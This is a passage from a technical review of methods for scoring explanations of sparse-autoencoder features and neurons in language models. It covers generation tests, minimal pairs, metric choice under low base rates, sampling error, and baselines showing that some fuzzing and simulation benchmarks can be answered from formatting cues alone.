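For Neuronpedia's method, predictive accuracy stayed between 0.52 and 0.70 in every layer, while generative accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.75. Part of the difference comes from the strict threshold, which counts a sentence as a failure even if it activates the feature at 40% of its maximum. The comparison between the two methods also favours *SAGE* because it revises its explanations by testing them on written sentences, much as the generative test does.

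Broad explanations are especially likely to fail when used to write test texts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia explained as web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation did not activate the feature, while texts written from a narrower explanation about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was explained as "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. A scorer could use either broad explanation to separate texts that activate the feature from random text with some success, because the activating texts fit the explanation. A writer, however, has to choose examples from everything the explanation covers, and most of those don't activate the feature.

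Generation scoring does not catch explanations that are too narrow. If the "stop" feature's explanation is "stop after don't", every text written from it will activate the feature. The explanation gets a perfect score, even though the feature also activates on "won't stop". An explanation that is too broad can also score well by chance, since a writer given "the word stop" might use the familiar phrase "don't stop" several times.

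One remedy is to test each explanation on texts written for competing explanations. Atkinson and Feucht describe how MAIA, a system for explaining neurons in image models, does this with prompts for generating images. A language model writes 14 prompts for each of three competing explanations. For each explanation, a second model then picks from all 42 prompts the seven whose images should activate the neuron most and the seven whose images should activate it least. In a text version of this test, the explanation "stop after don't" would be tested on "won't stop" sentences written for a broader explanation, and would wrongly predict that the feature does not activate on them.

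### Feature sensitivity

When a text written to match an explanation doesn't activate the feature, the explanation may be wrong, or the feature may be unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these two causes by leaving out the explanation. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short snippets that activate a feature and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

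Of the 2,061 features that could be tested for sensitivity in an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had explanation scores of at least 0.9 on a standard automated test. Most of these were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24. A good explanation score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will fire on new text of the kind described.

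To check whether the generated texts resembled a feature's activating examples, human annotators compared generated texts and real activating texts with those examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as "unrelated". They rated 83% of the real activating texts as indistinguishable.

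Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Absorption by more specific features is one possible cause. These figures cover only fairly common features that still fire when the surrounding text is cut to ten tokens on each side. These criteria excluded about half of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, and those features may behave differently.

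### Minimal pairs and edge cases

If a feature fires on one long sentence and not on another, many differences could be responsible. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one word or piece of context, so a change in activation has an obvious cause. *SAGE* gives an example much like the "stop" feature, in which Neuronpedia explained a Qwen3-4b feature as English negative contractions with "n't". Test sentences with "can't" activated the feature, but those with "won't" or "don't" left it at zero.

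Pairs of opposites are useful test cases because an explanation often names only one end of a scale. Huang and colleagues studied a neuron with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy", then replaced the adjective with an opposite such as "drastic". The neuron responded about equally to both versions, so it seems to track the size of a change, whether large or small. Opposites explained at least six of the 100 recall failures the researchers inspected by hand.

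A small set for the "stop" feature shows how to combine such pairs. The feature fires on "stop" directly after "don't" or "won't". Wrong predictions are in bold:

| Text | Feature fires | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now | yes | yes | yes |
| We won't stop now | yes | yes | **no** |
| We will stop now | no | **yes** | no |
| Don't start now | no | no | no |
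| The bus stop is new | no | **yes** | no |
| I don't like this stop | no | **yes** | unclear |

"We won't stop now" and "We will stop now" differ in one word, and the change in activation shows that "stop" alone is not enough. "Don't start now" tests for the opposite mistake. Both explanations in the table pass it, but "text containing don't or won't", which scored 0.99 with hard negatives in the previous section, fails. The last row depends on whether "after" means "directly after", so the explanation needs clearer wording before anyone can test it on that sentence.

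The broad explanation is wrong on three of the six texts, but that rate depends on which texts the writer chose. Adding ten more sentences about bus stops would make it much higher. An adversarial set shows which errors an explanation makes, but not how often it would make them on ordinary text.

Even the correct explanation, "stop after don't or won't", leaves some cases open. These variations test whether the feature follows the meaning or the exact string:

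- Negation in another form, as in "do not stop" or "never stop".
- Quotation, as in "The sign said 'Don't stop here'", where the writer is only reporting the words.
- Another language, such as the Spanish "no pares".
- Rare spellings, such as "dont stop" or "DON'T STOP", which the model may split into different tokens.

Spelling can matter a great deal. According to *SAGE*, another feature in Qwen3-4b fires on "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not on "Amnesty International", "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" or "hamster". No description of meaning would predict that list. The "can't" feature, however, fires with either a straight or a curly apostrophe.

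In 2024 EleutherAI noted that language models were not good at writing near misses, such as negations or texts that almost contain a concept. The group proposed editing real activating text instead, by replacing the activating token with a synonym or having a model rewrite the context around it. Edited text also stays closer to what the subject model normally reads.

### Searching until an explanation fails

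A writer who sees the activations can use each result to plan the next text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to test features that seem to represent reasoning. They began with features that fire more strongly on worked solutions than on ordinary web text, the criterion earlier studies had used to identify "reasoning features".

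They first inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into web text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activations of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Many of the features therefore seem to respond, at least in part, to particular words common in worked solutions.

For the features that passed, Gemini 3 Pro hypothesized what each one detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real activating solutions that kept the reasoning but should not activate it. If the feature's highest activation on the original solutions was 10, its activation had to exceed 5 on the text without reasoning and stay below 0.5 on the paraphrase. The search ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

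None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not reasoning followed. The thresholds are strict enough to rule out weak, noisy activations as the explanation for this result.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that any of these features fires on all reasoning and nothing else. It is weaker evidence about how often the explanation "reasoning" would give wrong predictions on ordinary text, because searching for failures doesn't measure how common they are. Ten rounds of writing test cases to break an explanation would probably produce exceptions to many useful ones. Running the same search on features with well-established explanations would show how many of those explanations also fail. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many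 features, which a test of single features can't detect.

### Revising the explanation

Counterexamples can also improve an explanation. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI raised simulation scores by adding a revision step. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, GPT-2 XL processed them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation based on the neuron's activations.

For the "stop" feature, GPT-4 might start with the explanation "the word stop" and propose the tests "We will stop now" and "We won't stop now". Only the second activates the feature, so GPT-4 might revise the explanation to "stop after a negative contraction". This is better, but another round could reveal that it is still too broad because it includes "can't stop" and "didn't stop". *SAGE* uses a longer loop of this kind to write explanations.

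Texts used to revise an explanation are no longer held out, so the final test needs new ones, preferably from a different writer. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* combines revision with a search for sentences that don't activate the feature despite closely resembling ones that do. It also breaks each explanation into components and refines it step by step, which improved explanation quality.

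A more careful explanation may score worse on the usual tasks. In a project from autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers explain 27 features after testing their own prompts on Neuronpedia. The researchers, who took care to include edge cases, wrote explanations that averaged 58% on detection, while those generated automatically by EleutherAI's delphi library averaged 85%. For one feature, the automatic explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while the human version, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

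Some of the human explanations may have been wrong, but that can't easily account for this example. A scorer that applied the longer version literally would accept every text that the shorter one covers. Its score could drop only on negatives containing "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in random text. The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, probably had trouble applying the longer wording. A revised explanation should be tested on new adversarial cases as well as on detection, because a lower detection score may only mean that the explanation has become harder to apply.

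### Failures with other causes

A failed prediction on a written text doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because the text may be unlike anything the subject model usually processes. Huang and colleagues' opposites include "The death of a loved one can have a superficial effect on a person", which is grammatical but odd. Written tests also tend to use single short sentences, while some features depend on much longer context. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring explanations could do badly on unusual text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

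A simple control is to cut real activating texts to the length of the written test texts. If the feature stops firing on the shortened texts, its failure to fire on the written ones is weak evidence about the explanation. Tian and colleagues applied this control before measuring sensitivity, and kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of their shortened examples.

Some features are hard to activate with written text even when the writer has direct information about them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write activating text from a feature's direction in the subject model's internal space, without an explanation. It failed to activate 11% of 512 SAE features, and rare features tended to be harder to activate. Some of the failures in generation scoring may also occur because the features are hard to activate.

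The writer may also misread a vague explanation. More than 30% of OpenAI's neuron explanations contain "related to" or similar wording, as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" could mean pizza toppings, Italian food or any food. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. Tian and colleagues found that adding automated descriptions to the writer's prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

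Vagueness in an explanation is a defect, because a human reader would face the same choice as the test writer, but a test should record it separately from a wrong prediction. Having two writers label each text before anyone runs the subject model would identify the unclear cases. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences, so their precision of 0.64 does not include failures caused by vagueness.

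The remaining possibility is that the feature itself is unreliable. This matters more for SAE features than for neurons, because a neuron is part of the subject model, while an SAE feature is an approximation learned by a second network. A wrong prediction about a neuron therefore counts against the explanation, but an SAE feature may itself miss cases of the concept it mostly tracks. Comparing sensitivity with generation scoring helps locate the fault. If texts written from the feature's examples activate it but texts written from its explanation don't, the explanation is probably wrong. If neither set activates it but the shortened originals still do, the problem is more likely to be in the SAE, and rewording the explanation will not fix it.

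## Metrics, base rates and thresholds: what a number means

Researchers usually reduce a scorer's answers to one number. They can use several formulas, which can give very different results for the same answers, especially when a feature fires rarely.

### Five measures and a rare feature

Five measures are common, and each leaves something out:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. When most of the test texts are negatives, it mainly reflects how the scorer handles negatives.
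- Balanced accuracy gives positives and negatives equal weight, however common each is, so it can't show what share of the accepted texts are false positives.
- F1 combines precision and recall. It leaves out the negatives that the scorer correctly rejects, and it changes with the share of positives in the test.
- AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives accepted against the share of negatives accepted as the cutoff for a "yes" moves. It depends only on the order of the ratings, so a high value doesn't tell anyone where to put the cutoff.
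- Pearson correlation is the only one of the five that takes account of how strongly the feature fires. It leaves out the scale of the predictions, and it also changes with the share of positives.

The base rate of a feature is the share of ordinary text on which it fires. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a typical SAE feature below 0.01%, so a base rate of 1 text in 10,000 is realistic. If an explanation of such a feature accepts 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.925.

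In a million texts, the feature fires on 100, and the explanation accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 5% of the other 999,900 texts, which is 49,995. Of the 50,085 texts that fit the explanation, the feature fires on 90, so precision is 0.18%. The table compares this with a test set of 100 positives and 100 random negatives:

| Measure | 100 positives, 100 negatives | A million ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
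| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, from yes-or-no answers | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.0018 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.0036 |
| Pearson correlation, from yes-or-no answers | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Only the mix of texts differs between the two columns. If q is the base rate, t the share of positives accepted and f the share of negatives accepted, then

precision = qt / [qt + (1 − q)f]

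When q is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is tiny too. To reach a precision of 0.5 in this example, the explanation could accept only about 0.009% of the negatives. A test with 100 negatives can't establish a rate that low, because an explanation that accepts 3% of all negatives still has a 5% chance of making no errors on 100 of them.

The explanation in the example is still informative, because a text that fits it is 18 times as likely to activate the feature as a random text. Some of the false positives may also come from scorer errors. Even with a perfect explanation, a scorer that wrongly marked 1% of the negatives as positive would have a precision of only about 1%. At such low base rates, precision over all text depends as much on how accurately the scorer applies the explanation as on the explanation itself.

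### Sanity checks for the measures

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 measures give lower scores to explanations that are too broad or too narrow. Its opening example is a neuron that fires on pictures of pets, with a test set of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, so neither measure alone can identify "pet" as the best explanation. Intersection over union can, because it divides the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". It always ranks explanations in the same order as F1.

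The two sanity checks do the same thing at random. Each starts from a list of which inputs contain the right concept. The missing labels test deletes about half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random ones until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. For the real neurons, the score fell in these shares of cases:

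| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Pearson, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% |
| Pearson, uniform sample | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

The measures that passed were F1, Pearson correlation, intersection over union, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and cosine similarity has another weakness, because adding a constant to a neuron's activations changes it. The difference in mean activation between texts with and without the concept failed the missing labels test. The generation method SASC uses a measure close to this one.

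Most of the failures occur because features fire rarely. If a feature has base rate q and a perfect explanation, doubling the number of positive labels adds false positives equal to a share q of all texts. Since negatives make up 1 − q of all texts, balanced accuracy falls by q / [2(1 − q)]. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the drop is 0.00005, too small for any realistic test to detect. But precision falls from 1 to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and the correlation to about 0.71.

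Reporting F1 instead of balanced accuracy does not fix a detection test. F1 passed on inputs that represent the whole dataset, but in a test with 100 positives and 100 random negatives, the explanation with doubled labels would wrongly accept an average of 0.01 negatives, so F1 would also stay close to 1. Pearson correlation depends on how the inputs are sampled too. In the table, it passes on a uniform sample and fails when half of the inputs are top examples. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found modest F1 scores for neurons with very high simulation scores.

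A second experiment used neurons with known concepts, mostly output neurons of classifiers. Oikarinen and colleagues paired every neuron with right and wrong explanations and measured how well each score separated the right pairs from the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. The average separation was 0.88 for Pearson correlation, 0.81 for F1, 0.80 for balanced accuracy and 0.66 for top-and-random correlation. Balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1, probably because most of the wrong explanations named an unrelated concept instead of a slightly broader one. It is reasonable for ruling out very bad explanations, but it distinguishes poorly between concepts like "pet" and "animal" when both are rare.

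### Estimating performance over all text

A uniform sample of ordinary text would suit F1 and Pearson correlation, but a small one is useless for a rare feature. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 200 texts has only a 2% chance of containing even one positive. Importance sampling gets around this. Researchers draw the informative texts more often than they occur, then correct for it by giving each text x the weight

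p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of drawing the text in a uniform sample, and q(x) is the probability with which they actually drew it.

The same idea can turn an ordinary detection result into an estimate for all text. Suppose a test uses all 100 positives from the million texts and 100 random negatives, and the scorer accepts 90 of the positives and 5 of the negatives. Each positive represents only itself, but each negative represents 9,999 texts. The estimated number of false positives is 5 × 9,999 = 49,995, which again gives a precision of 0.18%. The false-positive estimate is very rough because it rests on five texts, and its standard error is about 22,000.

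The estimate of false positives becomes more precise if researchers sample more heavily from the negatives most likely to be false positives. Suppose an embedding model that needs little compute picks out the tenth of the negatives most similar to the explanation, and this tenth contains all the false positives. Researchers draw 80 negatives from it and 20 from the rest. The scorer accepts about 40 of the 80, each of which represents about 1,250 texts. The estimate is still about 50,000 false positives, but its standard error falls to about 5,600. Random sampling would need about 15 times as many negatives to be as precise.

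Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, developed a method of this kind for studies in which people judge explanations of neurons in image models. They wanted the correlation over a whole dataset, but having people label 50,000 images for a single neuron and explanation would cost about 600 dollars. The sampling probabilities that give the most precise estimate are

q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) × c̄(x)|

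Here ā(x) is the neuron's activation on image x and c̄(x) is the label for whether the concept is present, both measured relative to their averages. Nobody knows the labels before the study, so SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplies rough ones. The researchers then mix the resulting sampling probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gets a 20% share. This caps each image's weight at 5, so one unexpected label can't dominate the result.

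In *Beyond Top Activations*, using a model to guide which images were sampled reduced the number needed by a factor of about 13. Together with a better way of combining answers from raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time, this cut the cost of the study by a factor of about 40. The gain depends on how well the guiding model, SigLIP, recognises the concept. With 180 images per neuron, the average relative error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts it recognised almost perfectly, but only from 27.1% to 26.8% for those it recognised hardly better than chance. Sampling by activation alone, an option when no suitable guide exists, was less precise than the full method but still much better than uniform sampling.

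Over all images, the best explanation method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. The paper doesn't test language models, but the method should suit them because the pipeline already records the feature's activation on every text, and most of the work is having the scorer read the texts.

### What 0.8 means

In 2023, Bills and colleagues singled out neuron explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, writing that, according to GPT-4, these "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variation in activations, so "most" is fair for the test excerpts. The qualifier "top-activating" matters because half of those excerpts contained the neuron's strongest activations. If just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored this high, that would be about 0.3%. Huang and colleagues later audited this group and counted about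 1,700, or 0.6%. Bills and colleagues added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

A score of 0.8 on another measure is a different claim. Balanced accuracy is 0.8 if, for example, the explanation accepts 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. With equal numbers of each, the correlation between those yes-or-no answers and the truth is only 0.6. When the two error rates are equal, as here, the conversion is

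correlation = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A correlation of 0.8 on such a test therefore requires a balanced accuracy of 0.9. Part of the difference is that guessing gives a correlation of 0 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

An AUROC of 0.8 means that a random positive gets a higher rating than a random negative 80% of the time. How well the ratings work as yes-or-no answers depends on their distribution. If the ratings of positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 0.72. An AUROC of 0.8 is therefore usually a weaker result than a balanced accuracy of 0.8, even though chance is 0.5 for both.

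Researchers also can't carry a cutoff from one test set to another, even if the measure stays the same. The explanation "the word stop" scored 0.995 with random negatives and 0.525 with hard ones, so it would pass a cutoff of 0.8 on the first test and fail it on the second. *Beyond Top Activations* shows that scores can change even when the test images don't. For neurons in one image model, explanations from the best method averaged 0.10 when the researchers combined the human ratings in one way, and 0.25 when they also used SigLIP's estimates. The method ranked first out of five both times. Rankings may therefore stay the same under a change of procedure that makes any fixed cutoff meaningless.

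### Sampling error

Scores also vary by chance, because every test uses a limited number of items. If an explanation gets a share s of n independent items right, the standard error is

√[s(1 − s) / n]

A score of 0.85 on 200 items has a standard error of about 0.025, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.90. Neuronpedia's fuzzing test is this size, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because the scorer judges several texts in one prompt and its errors may therefore cluster. Neuronpedia also runs the scorer at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its answers partly random, so scoring the same items again can give a different result.

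The difference between two explanations' scores is even less certain than either score alone. If both score around 0.85 on separate sets of 200 items, a difference of less than about 0.07 could easily be chance. Testing both on the same items usually helps, because an item that is hard to judge then affects both scores.

SAEBench uses only 14 texts per feature, so a score of 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly 0.19 either way. Individual scores are therefore too noisy for choosing features. The average over 1,000 features can still be precise enough for comparing SAEs, because most of the errors cancel out.

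### What to compare a score with

Chance is the obvious baseline, but a control with random explanations is more informative because it shows how scores vary when the explanation has nothing to do with the feature. Paulo and colleagues ran one with 100 positives and 100 negatives per feature. The table gives median scores, with the range of the middle half in brackets:

| Explanation | Fuzzing | Detection |
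|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Written for the feature | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

The median score for random explanations is close to chance. If each one amounted to a coin flip for each text, the middle half of the scores would run from about 0.48 to 0.52, but a quarter of them are above 0.57 on fuzzing. Some random explanations must therefore fit their features partly by accident, perhaps because they are vague. This makes a score of 0.57 poor evidence for an explanation, even though it is well above 0.5. The median score for explanations written for their features is about halfway between the random median and a perfect score.

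Shuffling the explanations between features, as Chen did for simulation, gives a similar control and keeps their length and style the same. A comparison with rules that predict activations without an explanation is still needed, because a scorer given a wrong explanation may not use the clues those rules rely on.

OpenAI's token lookup table is a harder baseline. The table ignores context, so an explanation can beat it only by predicting something about context, such as the "don't" before "stop". An explanation that loses to the table has left out information that was available from the tokens alone. It may still be useful, because the table can hold an entry for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, which is too many to read as a description.

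Human-written explanations help show how much of a low score is due to the explainer. If a person working from the same examples can't do better, the feature may be hard to describe, or the test may be too crude to reward a better description. But human scores aren't a fixed upper limit. In EleutherAI's 2024 comparison, one researcher explained 35 features, compared with 350 for the models, so the human average was uncertain. The group also noted that people don't necessarily write explanations to score well on fuzzing and detection, and that explanations people find good might need a different measure.

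### How the use decides the threshold

Someone browsing features can accept a low threshold. A researcher who searches millions of explanations for "sarcasm" loses a minute or two on a wrong result, because the mistake is soon clear from the feature's top examples. A strict cutoff could hide a useful feature just because its explanation was clumsy. EleutherAI envisions a pipeline of this kind, in which researchers first map out the relevant features using scores that take little compute, then examine them with more compute-intensive methods.

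For this purpose, the ranking matters more than the value of the score. *Beyond Top Activations* includes a small check of whether better-scoring methods help people find useful neurons. For each class in an image dataset, the researchers picked the neuron whose explanation was closest to the class name and measured how well it recognised that class. On a ten-class dataset, the method with the highest correlation scores of the four tested found neurons with an average AUROC of 0.787, while the lowest-scoring method's neurons averaged 0.697. On a dataset of places, however, the top two methods were nearly tied and the bottom two changed order. Four methods are too few to show how closely the scores track usefulness.

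Using a feature as a monitor requires much more. Suppose the rare feature from the base-rate example has the explanation "instructions for making weapons", and a company wants an alert for every such text. Precision and recall then swap, as Oikarinen and colleagues explain for any neuron used as a classifier. The explanation's recall, the share of firing texts that fit it, becomes the monitor's precision, so 90% of alerts are justified. The explanation's precision, the share of fitting texts on which the feature fires, becomes the monitor's recall, so only 0.18% of dangerous texts trigger an alert. If the scorer judged the texts correctly, the monitor would raise 100 alerts, 90 of them justified, and miss 49,995 dangerous texts, even though the explanation's balanced accuracy is 0.925.

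Before relying on the feature, the company would therefore need to test it directly on many texts that people have confirmed contain such instructions, including unusual ones. It would also need far more harmless texts than a detection test uses. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless texts trigger a false alert, it would have to run about 30,000 of them without a single alert. Raising the monitor's activation threshold would reduce false alerts but make the monitor miss more dangerous texts, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

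## Test items that can be answered without reading the explanation

A score above chance is evidence for an explanation only if the test items can't be answered correctly without it. Researchers found this problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple word-based classifier labelled many test items correctly without the premise, because the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for certain answers. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) made accuracy without the premise a baseline for other models to beat.

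In October 2026, Chen applied the same idea to explanation scores by leaving out the explanation. An explanation-free rule answers using only how an item is constructed: the positions of the tokens, which tokens are marked, and which text each token belongs to. It can't use the explanation or the words of the text. One such rule is "Yes if the ninth token is marked."

Chen proposes reporting every score beside that of the best rule that doesn't use the explanations, tested on the same items. A score then counts as evidence about the explanations only if it is higher than the rule's score and falls to the rule's level or below when researchers shuffle the explanations between features. The first condition guards against items that a rule can answer without the explanations. The second detects a scorer that beats the rule without relying on the explanations, for example by using a general sense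 of which words tend to activate features.

### The peak in the middle

Chen's largest sample is 500 random features from an SAE on GPT-2 small, for which Neuronpedia stores 1,001 fuzzing runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer in all but one run. A typical run has 20 snippets on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't, far fewer than the 100 of each in Neuronpedia's description of the test.

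Neuronpedia cuts each activating snippet around the token with the highest activation. With eight tokens on either side, that token is the ninth of 17, which was its position in 91.3% of the activating snippets.

Such snippets would make simulation easy. Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on the ninth token of all 20 positives and nowhere else, and a rule predicts 1 on the ninth token of every snippet and 0 on the rest. The rule picks out 25 of the 425 tokens, including all 20 on which the feature fires, so its correlation is √[20 × 400 / (25 × 405)], or 0.89. In general, the score of this rule is

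r = (μ_c − μ_o) √[π(1 − π)] / σ

where μ_c and μ_o are the average activations on central and other tokens, π is the share of tokens that are central, and σ is the standard deviation of all the activations. The explanation doesn't appear in the formula. Real features also fire on neighbouring tokens and vary in strength, but the rule still averaged 0.732 over the 500 features. On 49 other features of the same SAE, Jev had the explanations and scored only 0.478 on snippets of this kind.

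Fuzzing items can also be answered from the position of the peak, because the marked tokens in a positive nearly always include it. The rule "yes if the centre token is marked" has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the stored scorers (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama). Neuronpedia's newer runs, on Gemma 2 2B, use 127-token snippets in which the peak can be anywhere, and the same rule scores only 0.552 on them.

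### Marks that give the answer away

The newer runs have a different cue, the number of marked tokens. In the code, each negative gets as many marks as the average number of tokens on which the feature fires at all, while a positive has marks only on tokens with at least 30% of its highest activation. Negatives therefore have more marks, averaging 3.6 against 1.9 in the GPT-2 runs and 19.9 against 9.2 in the Gemma runs, although Neuronpedia describes them as having random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as in the positives. Every negative for a feature also has the same number of marks. This goes back to 2024, when EleutherAI gave each wrongly marked text the average number of marks across all examples.

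A rule that answers yes unless a text has exactly the negatives' number of marks does about as well as the centre rule on the GPT-2 runs, and far better on the Gemma runs:

| Fuzzing items | Rule using one position | Rule counting marks | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (1,001 runs) | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (27 runs) | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
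| delphi, default settings | 0.978 | 0.944 | not run |
| delphi, centred snippets | 0.994 | 0.935 | not run |

Chen produced the delphi items by running the library's code on 50 features. By default, delphi no longer centres its 32-token snippets, but it always marks position 24 (counting from zero) in a negative, along with at least one other token. Only 4.3% of positives have a mark there, so answering "yes" unless position 24 is marked is nearly always right. With centring turned on, the peaks also fall on position 24, and this rule drops to chance. But the negatives then all have a mark at position 31 as well, which can be used to identify them instead. Chen found the position-31 rule only after seeing the data, so its 0.994 is somewhat optimistic.

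The Neuronpedia results depend on marks that Chen reconstructed, because the site stores each item's text, its activations and the scorer's answer, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. The stored activations determine the marks on positives and the number of marks on negatives. Only the positions of the marks on negatives depend on the random seed. The code resets this seed each time, so in Chen's reconstruction the marks fall on the same few positions in every negative and almost never on the centre.

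If the marks had instead landed at random, about 21% of the GPT-2 negatives (3.6 marks on 17 tokens) would have a mark on the centre token, and the centre rule would score 0.880. That is still above the scorers' average, but the rule would beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule doesn't use positions, so its score would still be 0.969 if the seed were wrong. This makes it stronger evidence that these items can be answered without the explanation, although it still assumes that Chen has the right marking code. The marking logic in the relevant files had not changed since November 2024, before the first of these runs.

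SAEBench's snippets are also centred. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes them as windows of 21 tokens around a chosen token. But Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the scorer snippets without marks, so it can't use rules about marks. Detection in general has this advantage. On Neuronpedia's snippets for 50 features, Jev's balanced accuracy in detection was 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

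### How well a rule about marks can do

Chen also derives a limit on every rule that uses only the marks. Let s be whatever the rule uses, such as the number of marks, and let P₊(s) and P₋(s) be the shares of positives and negatives with each value of s. If the rule accepts a share q₊ of the positives and q₋ of the negatives, its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + q₊ − q₋). The best possible rule accepts exactly those values of s that are more common among positives. The difference q₊ − q₋ then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

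TV = ½ Σ |P₊(s) − P₋(s)|

The sum runs over all values of s. No rule that uses only s can do better than this, so

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

Suppose positives have one, two or three marks equally often, and every negative has exactly two. The average is the same for both, but TV is ½(1/3 + 2/3 + 1/3), or 2/3, so the limit is 0.83, which the rule "yes unless there are two marks" reaches. Removing the cue therefore requires matching the whole distribution of marks, not just the average. TV is then zero, and every rule about marks has an expected score of 0.5.

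### Top excerpts listed first

The third cue is the order of the excerpts in OpenAI's public data for simulation, which lists each neuron's five top excerpts before its five random ones. A rule that predicts 1 on every token of the first five excerpts and 0 on the rest averaged 0.227 over Chen's sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. The rule scored higher than the simulator on 287 of the neurons.

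GPT-4 can't have used this cue, because it wasn't given the order of the excerpts. Chen also came up with the rule after looking at the data. The result is still informative, because it measures how much of the score a simulator can get if it distinguishes top excerpts from random ones but can't identify which tokens activate the neuron.

To separate these two skills, Chen splits the pooled correlation into a part from within texts and a part from between them:

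r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

r_w is the correlation between activations and predictions over all tokens, after subtracting each text's average activation from its activations and its average prediction from its predictions. It measures how well the simulator picks out the right tokens within a text. r_b is the correlation between the texts' average activations and their average predictions, weighted by text length. η² is the share of the variation in activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

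If a prediction is constant within each text, η̂ is 1 and the first term is zero. The score is then r_b η, which can't exceed η. Suppose a neuron fires with equal strength on 10 of the 64 tokens in each top excerpt and is silent elsewhere. Then η is 0.29, so a simulator could reach that score just by identifying the top excerpts. For the 400 real neurons, η averaged 0.288, which is higher than the scores of both GPT-4 and Jev. So a pooled score of 0.16 or 0.20 on this benchmark isn't enough to show that a simulator finds the right tokens.

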